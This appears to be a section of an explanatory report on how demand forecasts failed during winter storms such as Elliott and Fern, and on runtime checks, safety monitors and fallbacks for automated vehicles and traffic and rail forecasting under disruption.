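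Suppose the invented operator made the same two errors on days when demand peaked at 10,000 MW. Its forecast would be 1,160 MW too low on the first day, and demand would exceed the top of the 90% interval by 831 MW. On the second day, the forecast would be 500 MW too low. The cumulative sum described earlier subtracts an allowance of 50 MW a day, so it would rise from zero to 1,110 MW and then to 1,560 MW. The limit for this sum is 1,600 MW, so the alarm would not go off.

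An error of 1,160 MW is 5.8 times the standard deviation of the operator's forecast errors. If those errors always followed the same normal distribution, one this large would occur about once in 800,000 years. Errors in extreme cold must therefore follow a much wider distribution, which can't be seen in data from ordinary days.

### Why extreme cold defeats demand models

Heating demand rises faster as the air gets colder. Heat pumps are efficient in mild cold, but in severe cold they need backup from electric resistance heaters, which use far more electricity for the same heat. According to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), this can make demand up to four times as high at −10°F (−23°C) as at freezing.

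Suppose the hypothetical operator's model has learned from ordinary winter days that each degree Fahrenheit of cold adds 40 MW of demand. If each degree below 15°F actually adds 80 MW, the demand forecast for 5°F will be 400 MW too low, even if the weather forecast is perfect. If the temperature is also 6°F lower than forecast, the demand forecast will be too low by another 480 MW.

A sudden drop in temperature makes this worse. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell by 42°F (23°C) in six hours during Winter Storm Elliott. Heaters then run continuously instead of switching on and off as they normally do, and strong winds push cold air into buildings. Several operators found that demand fell much less than usual overnight.

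Most of the operators' models used only three years of past demand, so some operators had no data for such low temperatures. Elliott also fell on a holiday weekend. Most operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but the cold outweighed this effect. Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures and still forecast demand incorrectly, so bad weather forecasts were only part of the problem.

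### Forecasts and reserves during Elliott

The inquiry compared 64 forecasts by eight operators, made one to four days ahead, with actual peak demand on 23 and 24 December. Only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.5% for 24 December. Forecasts generally improved as the day approached. PJM's first forecast for 23 December was 14% too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’*. PJM had little warning from its recent record, since its error in forecasting the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December.

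The operators believed they had enough reserves. PJM's plan for the winter showed 16,233 MW of reserves at normal peak demand and 9,318 MW at extreme peak demand, even with no wind or solar power. PJM also expected that it could call on customers to cut their use by about 7,600 MW. It then lost nearly 33,000 MW of generation in 24 hours. PJM first estimated that customers had cut their use by 7,400 MW, but later found that they had cut it by only about 3,500 MW.

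The table shows how much generation each operator lost unexpectedly and how much demand it deliberately cut off to keep the grid stable.

| Operator | Generation lost | Demand cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | 6,500 MW by mid-morning on 23 December | 1,500 MW, then about 3,200 MW the next day |
| Duke Energy's two operators in the Carolinas | about 2,000 MW | about 1,960 MW |
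| Louisville Gas and Electric–Kentucky Utilities | about 1,400 MW | over 300 MW |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | over 1,000 MW | 95 MW |
| Santee Cooper, South Carolina | over 800 MW | 86 MW |
| Southern Company | about 1,400 MW | none |
| PJM | nearly 33,000 MW | none |

Imports also affected whether operators had to cut off customers. Southern received 1,000 MW from Florida and avoided cuts, while the Kentucky operator began cutting off customers as it lost 400 MW of emergency imports. Neighbouring operators had counted on one another for help, but the storm hit them at almost the same time.

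### How much the forecast errors mattered

FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) reports that TVA's forecast error during Elliott was 4.25%. At a peak of roughly 32,000 MW, that is about 1,400 MW, or around a fifth of the generation TVA had lost by mid-morning on 23 December. Even an error of 11.6% would have been only about 3,700 MW. The American Public Power Association reports that the storm affected 38 of TVA's 232 generating units, mostly because instruments froze.

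Forecast errors may have mattered more in the Carolinas, where one operator's day-ahead forecast was off by 10%. For an operator with 20,000 MW of demand, a 10% error would be 2,000 MW, equal to the total generation that Duke's two operators lost.

Blame for a power shortage can't be divided exactly between forecast error and plant failures, because a grid can withstand either alone but fail when they coincide. Suppose an operator forecasts demand of 8,840 MW and has 10,500 MW of plant ready, a margin of 1,660 MW. Demand reaches 10,000 MW, and 13% of the plant fails, the same share of capacity that the eastern US lost at the worst point of Winter Storm Elliott. That leaves 9,135 MW, so the operator must cut off 865 MW of demand. If no plant had failed, the operator would have had 500 MW to spare. If the forecast had been right and the operator had kept the same margin above it, 10,144 MW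 would have remained after the failures, just enough to meet demand.

Low forecasts may also have caused some of the generation losses. Many gas plants had not bought fuel in advance, and by the time operators asked them to run, none was available. A higher forecast might have led operators to call on these plants earlier. But the inquiry concludes that accurate forecasts alone could not have made up for such a large loss of generation.

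The inquiry recommended that operators study what drives demand in extreme cold, including how many homes use resistance heating, and investigate why they have underestimated it in the past. It also recommended planning several days ahead for the combined uncertainty in demand, fuel and plant availability, and paying generators for the cost of preparing even if the grid never needs them.

### Forecasts in later winters

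Forecasts were much better in January 2025. Across the ten operators and regional coordinators in the official review, the largest underestimates ranged from 2.7% to 9.2%, and every error at peak demand was below 3%. The review gives these figures for the forecasters with the clearest comparisons:

| Forecaster | Elliott, 2022 | Heather, January 2024 | Enzo, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern (covers Southern Company) | 4.7% | 1.69% | 0.5% |
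| TVA | 4.25% | – | 2.73% |
| One operator in the Carolinas | 10% | – | under 0.5% |

Progress since Elliott was not steady everywhere. The largest underestimate in the January 2024 storms was 14%, compared with 12.5% in Elliott. (The latter figure is higher than the 11.6% in the presentation, possibly because it isn't limited to daily peaks.)

Forecasts in the winter of 2025–26 erred in both directions. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) reports temperatures lower than forecast in December 2025. During Winter Storm Fern in late January, PJM instead overestimated demand. According to its *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), it had to choose by 9 a.m. on 23 January which gas plants to run over the weekend and until the morning of 27 January. It expected demand to reach 147,347 MW on the 27th, which would have been a winter record. Demand never exceeded 140,049 MW during the storm,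 so the forecast was at least 7,298 MW, or 5.2%, too high.

Most of this error came from the weather forecast. By PJM's reasoning, each degree Fahrenheit of extra cold adds roughly 1,000 MW of demand at such temperatures. The temperature, adjusted for wind, was 6°F higher than forecast, which would account for about 6,000 MW of the error. Closed schools and offices also reduced demand. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools typically announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

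The storm is almost invisible in PJM's monthly average forecast errors. The average hourly error in January was 1.73%, according to Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, slightly lower than the 1.78% in their report for December and the 1.76% in their report for February. S&P Global quotes a critic, Silverstein, who called such averages "wholly inappropriate" for judging demand forecasts, because what matters is the size of the misses.

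### Whether better forecasting deserves the credit

Operators did not have to cut customers' power to reduce demand in January 2025 or during Fern. Better forecasting is one of several possible reasons. Another is that the January 2025 storms were easier to forecast. Temperatures in the south-east fell by an average of about 18°F over 12 hours, compared with 35°F during Elliott. An operator could separate the effect of better models from that of easier storms by running its old and new models on both Elliott and the January 2025 storms.

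Winter Storm Fern is not a good test of whether operators have stopped underestimating demand. NERC's chief executive told Congress that the storm was milder than first forecast and that closures reduced demand (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). PJM overestimated demand by 7,300 MW, and an underestimate of the same size would have left it needing that much more power than it had planned for.

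Generators also performed better during Fern than during Elliott. At the worst point of Elliott, fuel problems put about 9,500 MW of PJM's generation out of action, and equipment problems another 28,000 MW. During Fern, the figures were about 1,600 MW and 18,000 MW, according to *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026). Total outages were nearly 18,000 MW lower, a difference more than twice PJM's forecast error for 27 January. Romero Luna attributes the fall in fuel problems to PJM's more cautious operation since Elliott, which included calling on plants earlier.

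Gas supply was more reliable too. Production in the north-east fell by about 30% during Elliott but only 5% during Fern. The US energy department also issued 20 emergency orders during the cold spell. One let PJM's plants exceed their emission limits, and 39 generating units with a combined capacity of about 5,200 MW did so. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, credits compulsory winter preparation and inspections of plants, among other changes.

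In its summary of the official review of Fern and another storm, Gianna, FERC credits preparation, early scheduling of plants, new reliability standards and the emergency orders, but lists load forecasting among the things that still need to improve. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some operators' forecasts improved, particularly in the south-east, but not that this improvement prevented power cuts.

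### Safeguards that don't wait for errors

An operator can prepare for a storm by applying the forecast errors, plant failures and lost imports from a past storm to its current demand and plants, and checking whether its reserves would be enough. The result depends on which scenario it uses. During Elliott, plants lost 32,500 MW more generation than NERC had assumed in its worst case for that winter. The Texas storm of February 2021, Winter Storm Uri, would have been a better guide, because plants there had failed about as quickly as TVA's and PJM's did in Elliott. The inquiry recommended that neighbouring regions run such scenarios jointly, so that they don't all count on the same imports.

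Grid operators can also hold more reserves when forecasts are more uncertain. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central US, sorts its past errors in forecasting demand, wind power and plant failures by the weather in which they occurred. Each day, it applies the errors from similar weather to every hour of the next seven days. It then checks whether it would have enough capacity in an average case, a one-in-ten case and a case at the 99.5% level. Before Elliott, this led it to schedule several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired plant early. Its reserves still ran low twice on 23 December, and it had to reduce exports, but it avoided widespread power cuts.

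The 99.5% level is the hardest to estimate because, as with tail calibration, there are few extreme cases to learn from. In January 2025, MISO, another operator in the central US, also used a model of forecast uncertainty to increase its reserves without having to declare an emergency. The official review doesn't measure how many shortages this prevented.

A simpler method is to add a fixed margin to the forecast. During Elliott, the Kentucky operator and Santee Cooper did this, and they had the lowest average errors of the eight operators for 24 December. Two operators chosen at random would have the two lowest errors only one time in 28, so the margin probably helped, although the inquiry doesn't report the same result for 23 December. Santee Cooper still had to cut off customers for 15 minutes on the 24th. In a storm like Fern, such a margin would have made the error larger.

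Several operators now compare forecasts from different models. The New England operator uses 14 demand models and weather data from 23 places, and the Texas operator uses four weather models. When the forecasts differ, the operator has a warning before any error occurs. But the forecasts can agree and still be wrong if the models were trained on the same mild winters or rely on the same weather forecast. The operators that use several models forecast well in January 2025, but others did too, so it is unclear how much this method contributed.

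Experienced staff can adjust a forecast for conditions missing from the model's training data. The Southeastern coordinator considers staff experience the main reason its forecasts improved, ahead of adding wind speed to its models. During Elliott, operators who understood how their forecasts worked did somewhat better than those who treated them as a black box. But experience can also mislead operators, as their assumptions about holiday demand did in that storm.

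Starting plants before the cold arrives protects against forecast errors and equipment failures, because staff have time to find and fix faults. Of the PJM units that had not run for at least four weeks before Elliott, 70.5% had an outage during the storm, compared with 45.5% of the others. Part of this gap may exist because units that run often are in better condition anyway.

During ten days around Fern, PJM's customers faced $805 million in extra payments to generators whose costs exceeded their market earnings. In the January 2024 storm, PJM had spent $53.5 million on cautious scheduling, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Gerri*. The overestimate of demand explains only part of the $805 million, because gas was also extremely expensive and PJM was worried about fuel shortages. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that Uri cost the Texas economy $80–130 billion, and the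 storm killed more than 200 people. Spending $805 million every winter on precautions would pay for itself if it prevented economic losses on that scale about once a century. It would be much harder to justify if it only prevented power cuts lasting a few hours, like most of those during Elliott.

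## Runtime checks and fallbacks in transport

A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 40 metres in three seconds. Its software has to accept or reject a forecast before the forecast's accuracy can be checked. Tracking past errors can show that a model has become worse, but it can't stop the car from acting on the next bad forecast.

### Checking a forecast before acting on it

Before an automated car forecasts how close it will pass to a pedestrian, its software can check that the camera images are recent, complete and changing, and that the camera and radar place the pedestrian in about the same spot. A grid forecasting package can stop with an error when data are missing, but a moving car must still be steered. Developers often neglect input validation. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, they train most models on clean records of road users' movements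 and assume that the software supplying this information works perfectly.

The software then checks whether the situation resembles the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar scenes well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2025) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

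The next check compares the forecast's uncertainty with the safety margin. Suppose the car should pass no closer than 1 metre, and the forecast distance is 2 metres with normally distributed errors. If their standard deviation is 0.3 metres, there is a 99.5% chance that the distance will be at least 2 − 2.576 × 0.3 = 1.23 metres, so the car can proceed. If the standard deviation is 0.6 metres, this lower bound falls to 0.45 metres and the car should slow down, although the forecast distance is still 2 metres.

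This check works only if the stated uncertainty is larger when errors are larger. In *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026), discarding a model's most uncertain traffic flow estimates steadily reduced the error of the rest.

Slowing down shortens the car's stopping distance and gives it time to take new measurements. If the input is invalid or the margin is still too small, the software switches to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, an emergency stop or a human driver.

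### Forecasting a breach of a safety limit

Sharifi and colleagues built a monitor that forecasts whether a vehicle is about to break a safety limit. For a vehicle that must stay within 5 metres of a centreline, the monitor forecasts

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 m,

so a value of zero or more is a breach. Its inputs are recent values of y, the recent outputs of the neural network that guides the vehicle, and conditions such as the weather. It doesn't need access to the network's internal workings, which a supplier may keep secret. The monitor forecasts quantiles of y for each of the next three seconds and gives a warning if the chosen quantile reaches zero in any of them. If the median is −1 metre and the 99.5% quantile is +0.2 metres, only a monitor using the higher quantile gives a warning.

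The monitor was tested on two simulated vehicles. The first was an aircraft that had to taxi along a runway and keep its heading within 5° of the centreline. Its 1,996 runs averaged 200 seconds and varied in time of day, cloud cover and starting position. The second was a car driving in clear weather, fog, rain or snow, with 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. The three-second horizon is the study's estimate of the minimum time a person needs to take over at 30 mph.

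Sharifi and colleagues compared four neural networks: the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), DeepAR, MQCNN and a basic sequence-to-sequence model. TFT predicted breaches best overall. The table gives its results for two quantiles, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Safety limit | Breaches predicted, median | Warnings correct, median | Breaches predicted, 99.5% quantile | Warnings correct, 99.5% quantile |
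|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft, heading | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car, distance | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The higher quantile caught far more breaches of the heading limit but gave more than two false warnings for every correct one. The other three models caught only 56–75% of these breaches at that quantile.

The aircraft's distance result probably makes the monitor look better than it is. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. Once it was on that line, it was easy to predict that it would still be there three seconds later. All four models were neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much they improve on assuming that the latest distance will persist.

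The percentages also count individual forecasts, not separate incidents. A warning counts as correct even if the breach is only one second away. The car's figure of 98.5% therefore doesn't mean a driver would get three seconds' notice of 98.5% of breaches.

TFT took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, which is fast enough for a vehicle that updates its controls every 10 milliseconds. However, Sharifi and colleagues ran the models on a data-centre graphics processor, so a vehicle's own computer might take longer. TFT used about 175 MB of memory when loaded. With a 12-second horizon and a longer input history, its memory use peaked at 700 MB, which is only 17.5% of the memory on a small embedded processor. TFT was less accurate at that horizon, and DeepAR did better.

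### Adjusting the safety margin during operation

A safety filter scores each action a vehicle plans to take and switches to a more cautious policy if the score is below a threshold. A filter that has learned its scores from data may score actions too high in unfamiliar conditions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore adjusts the threshold based on the filter's recent mistakes.

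After each step, the filter uses the new camera image to recalculate the previous action's score and records how much too high the original score was. It then adds a margin, equal to a quantile of these past overestimates, to the basic threshold. Adaptive conformal inference chooses the quantile, raising it after each overestimate that exceeds the current margin. For example, a fixed filter with a threshold of 0.1 accepts a planned action that scores 0.5. If the chosen quantile of past overestimates is 0.6, the adaptive threshold is roughly 0.7, so the adaptive filter switches to the cautious policy.

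Huriot and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drove to a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The target is the share of steps on which an overestimate may exceed the margin.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the cautious policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
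| Adaptive, 50% target | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter used the cautious policy about as often as the fixed one, so it must have reduced unsafe steps mainly by switching at better times. Both filters cut the number of goals reached by about 80% or more. In a simpler simulation with random disturbances to speed and steering, the car averaged 17.8 unsafe steps out of about 600 without a filter, 3.4 with the fixed filter and 2.4 with the adaptive one. The car reached every goal in all three cases.

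In these figures, a step counts as unsafe if the learned safety score is too low, whether or not the car crashes. The same score controls the filter, so it also determines how well the filter appears to work. Huriot and colleagues don't report how often the car hit an obstacle. Their guarantee covers only the long-run rate of large overestimates, and a single one could cause a collision. They assume only that the cautious policy is the safest one available according to the learned scores, not that it is safe.

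### Traffic and passenger forecasts during disruption

Traffic controllers and rail operators usually have minutes or hours to respond, but their forecasts also get worse during disruption. *Towards Resilient Transportation* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network on traffic speeds from 1,843 stretches of Tokyo expressway. Its average error was 41% higher during accidents than in normal traffic when accident data was included as an input, and 72% higher when it was not. The increases were 33% with accident data and 38% without it in San Diego, and 36% and 42% in the San Francisco Bay Area. In live use, the model would receive accident data only after someone reported the accident.

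That model produces only point forecasts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, measured error and stated uncertainty for three pretrained models on congestion-prone stretches of Californian freeway. For Bay Area speeds an hour ahead, the average error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph during transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic, which include ordinary rush hours as well as incidents. The models' 90% intervals didn't widen nearly enough to match the larger errors, and covered only 55–72% of actual speeds during transitions.

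The models' prediction intervals had the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. Early in the rush hour, traffic moving at 55 mph may keep flowing or may slow to 15 mph. The models tended to centre their intervals on speeds in between, which rarely last. Adaptive conformal inference changes only the width, and raised coverage during transitions by just 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points across the two areas studied. Replacing some of each model's sampled forecasts with past outcomes from the same sensor raised coverage by 3 to 16 points, but made the intervals 50–80% wider.

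Even perfect forecasts would show some of this shortfall, because the test identified transitions from the speeds that followed, which is like judging weather forecasts only on days when extremes occurred. But better coverage was possible, since a simple method that sampled only from past outcomes covered about 82% of speeds during the same transitions.

Disagreement between two forecasts of rail passenger demand can be an early sign of trouble. Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions*, used one model to forecast passenger totals at 12 Copenhagen stations and another to forecast trips between each pair of stations. The forecast trips should add up to the forecast station totals, but generally did not. In periods with cancelled trains, the mean squared error of the station forecasts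 was about 33% higher than in undisrupted periods, and the mean squared disagreement between the two forecasts was about 74% higher.

An operator can calculate the disagreement before any passengers travel, but it doesn't give a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Periods with long delays were also busier, so heavier demand may explain part of the increase in both error and disagreement.

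Percentage errors can hide this kind of deterioration. In *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026), the average error in simulated travel times was 9.7% over all test cases but only 6.5% during road blockages. The error in seconds was no smaller during blockages, but trips took longer, so the same error was a smaller percentage of the travel time.

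A traffic controller may do better to fall back on a simple forecast during an incident. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), the learned model's error for queues during incidents was 8.9 times that of persistence, which assumes the last observed value will continue, one step ahead and 5.9 times six steps ahead. But persistence gives the same forecast whatever the traffic lights do, so a controller can't use it to choose between signal plans. The controller would also need a fallback for the signals, such as a fixed timetable.

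### How a fallback can fail

A fallback adds much less protection if the same fault can disable both it and the main system. Suppose the main system fails on one trip in 1,000 and the fallback independently fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. Both then fail on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's failures come from a dirty camera that the fallback also uses, both fail on about one trip in 10,000.

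Huriot and colleagues' filter has this weakness because its cautious policy relies on the same images and learned scores as the check that activates it. The monitor by Sharifi and colleagues needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's recent distance from the centreline. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a real aircraft would need an instrument such as a satellite positioning receiver, which can also fail.

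A rarely used fallback is hard to test. If a car needs it on one trip in 1,000, then 100,000 trips include only about 100 uses. Even if it works every time, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, because a fallback that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 100 successes in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Developers can trigger the fallback on a test track, but they also need to recreate the conditions in which the main system fails, such as fog or a broken sensor.

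If false alarms activated a fallback too often, many drivers would start to ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off. Suppose a monitor catches every breach and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe three-second periods. If half of all periods contain a breach, as they might in a deliberately difficult simulation, 99% of alarms are correct. If only one period in 10,000 does, about 1% are correct, and the driver gets about 12 false alarms an hour.

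Sharifi and colleagues treat false alarms as less harmful than missed breaches, since an aircraft that stops unnecessarily while taxiing mainly causes delays. On a busy road, however, an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a collision.

The system can also return to its normal forecasts too early. On the Montréal metro, trains can run irregularly and travel times can remain uncertain even after staff report an incident as resolved (Belzile, 2026, *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks*). The operator should therefore wait until the gaps between trains are regular before relying on the normal forecasts again.

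### From simulation to service

Sharifi and colleagues and Huriot and colleagues tested their methods only in simulation, as Valentin did with the robot localisation monitor. *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), another simulation study, lists several things developers would need to account for on real roads, including driver behaviour, whether automated cars follow the suggested routes, sensor delays and unreliable communications. Its controller was also given the exact time and place of each simulated incident in advance, whereas a real controller would have to work with late or incomplete reports.

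The studies of Tokyo, Californian and Copenhagen traffic tested forecasts against real measurements afterwards, so nobody had acted on the forecasts. Forecasts in service can change what happens next. According to *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026), predicted traffic during Hurricane Frances in 2004 influenced a decision not to use contraflow, which opens lanes on both sides of a road to traffic in one direction, on the I-75 motorway in Georgia. Comparing that forecast with the traffic that followed could show how accurate it was, but not whether contraflow would have helped people leave sooner.
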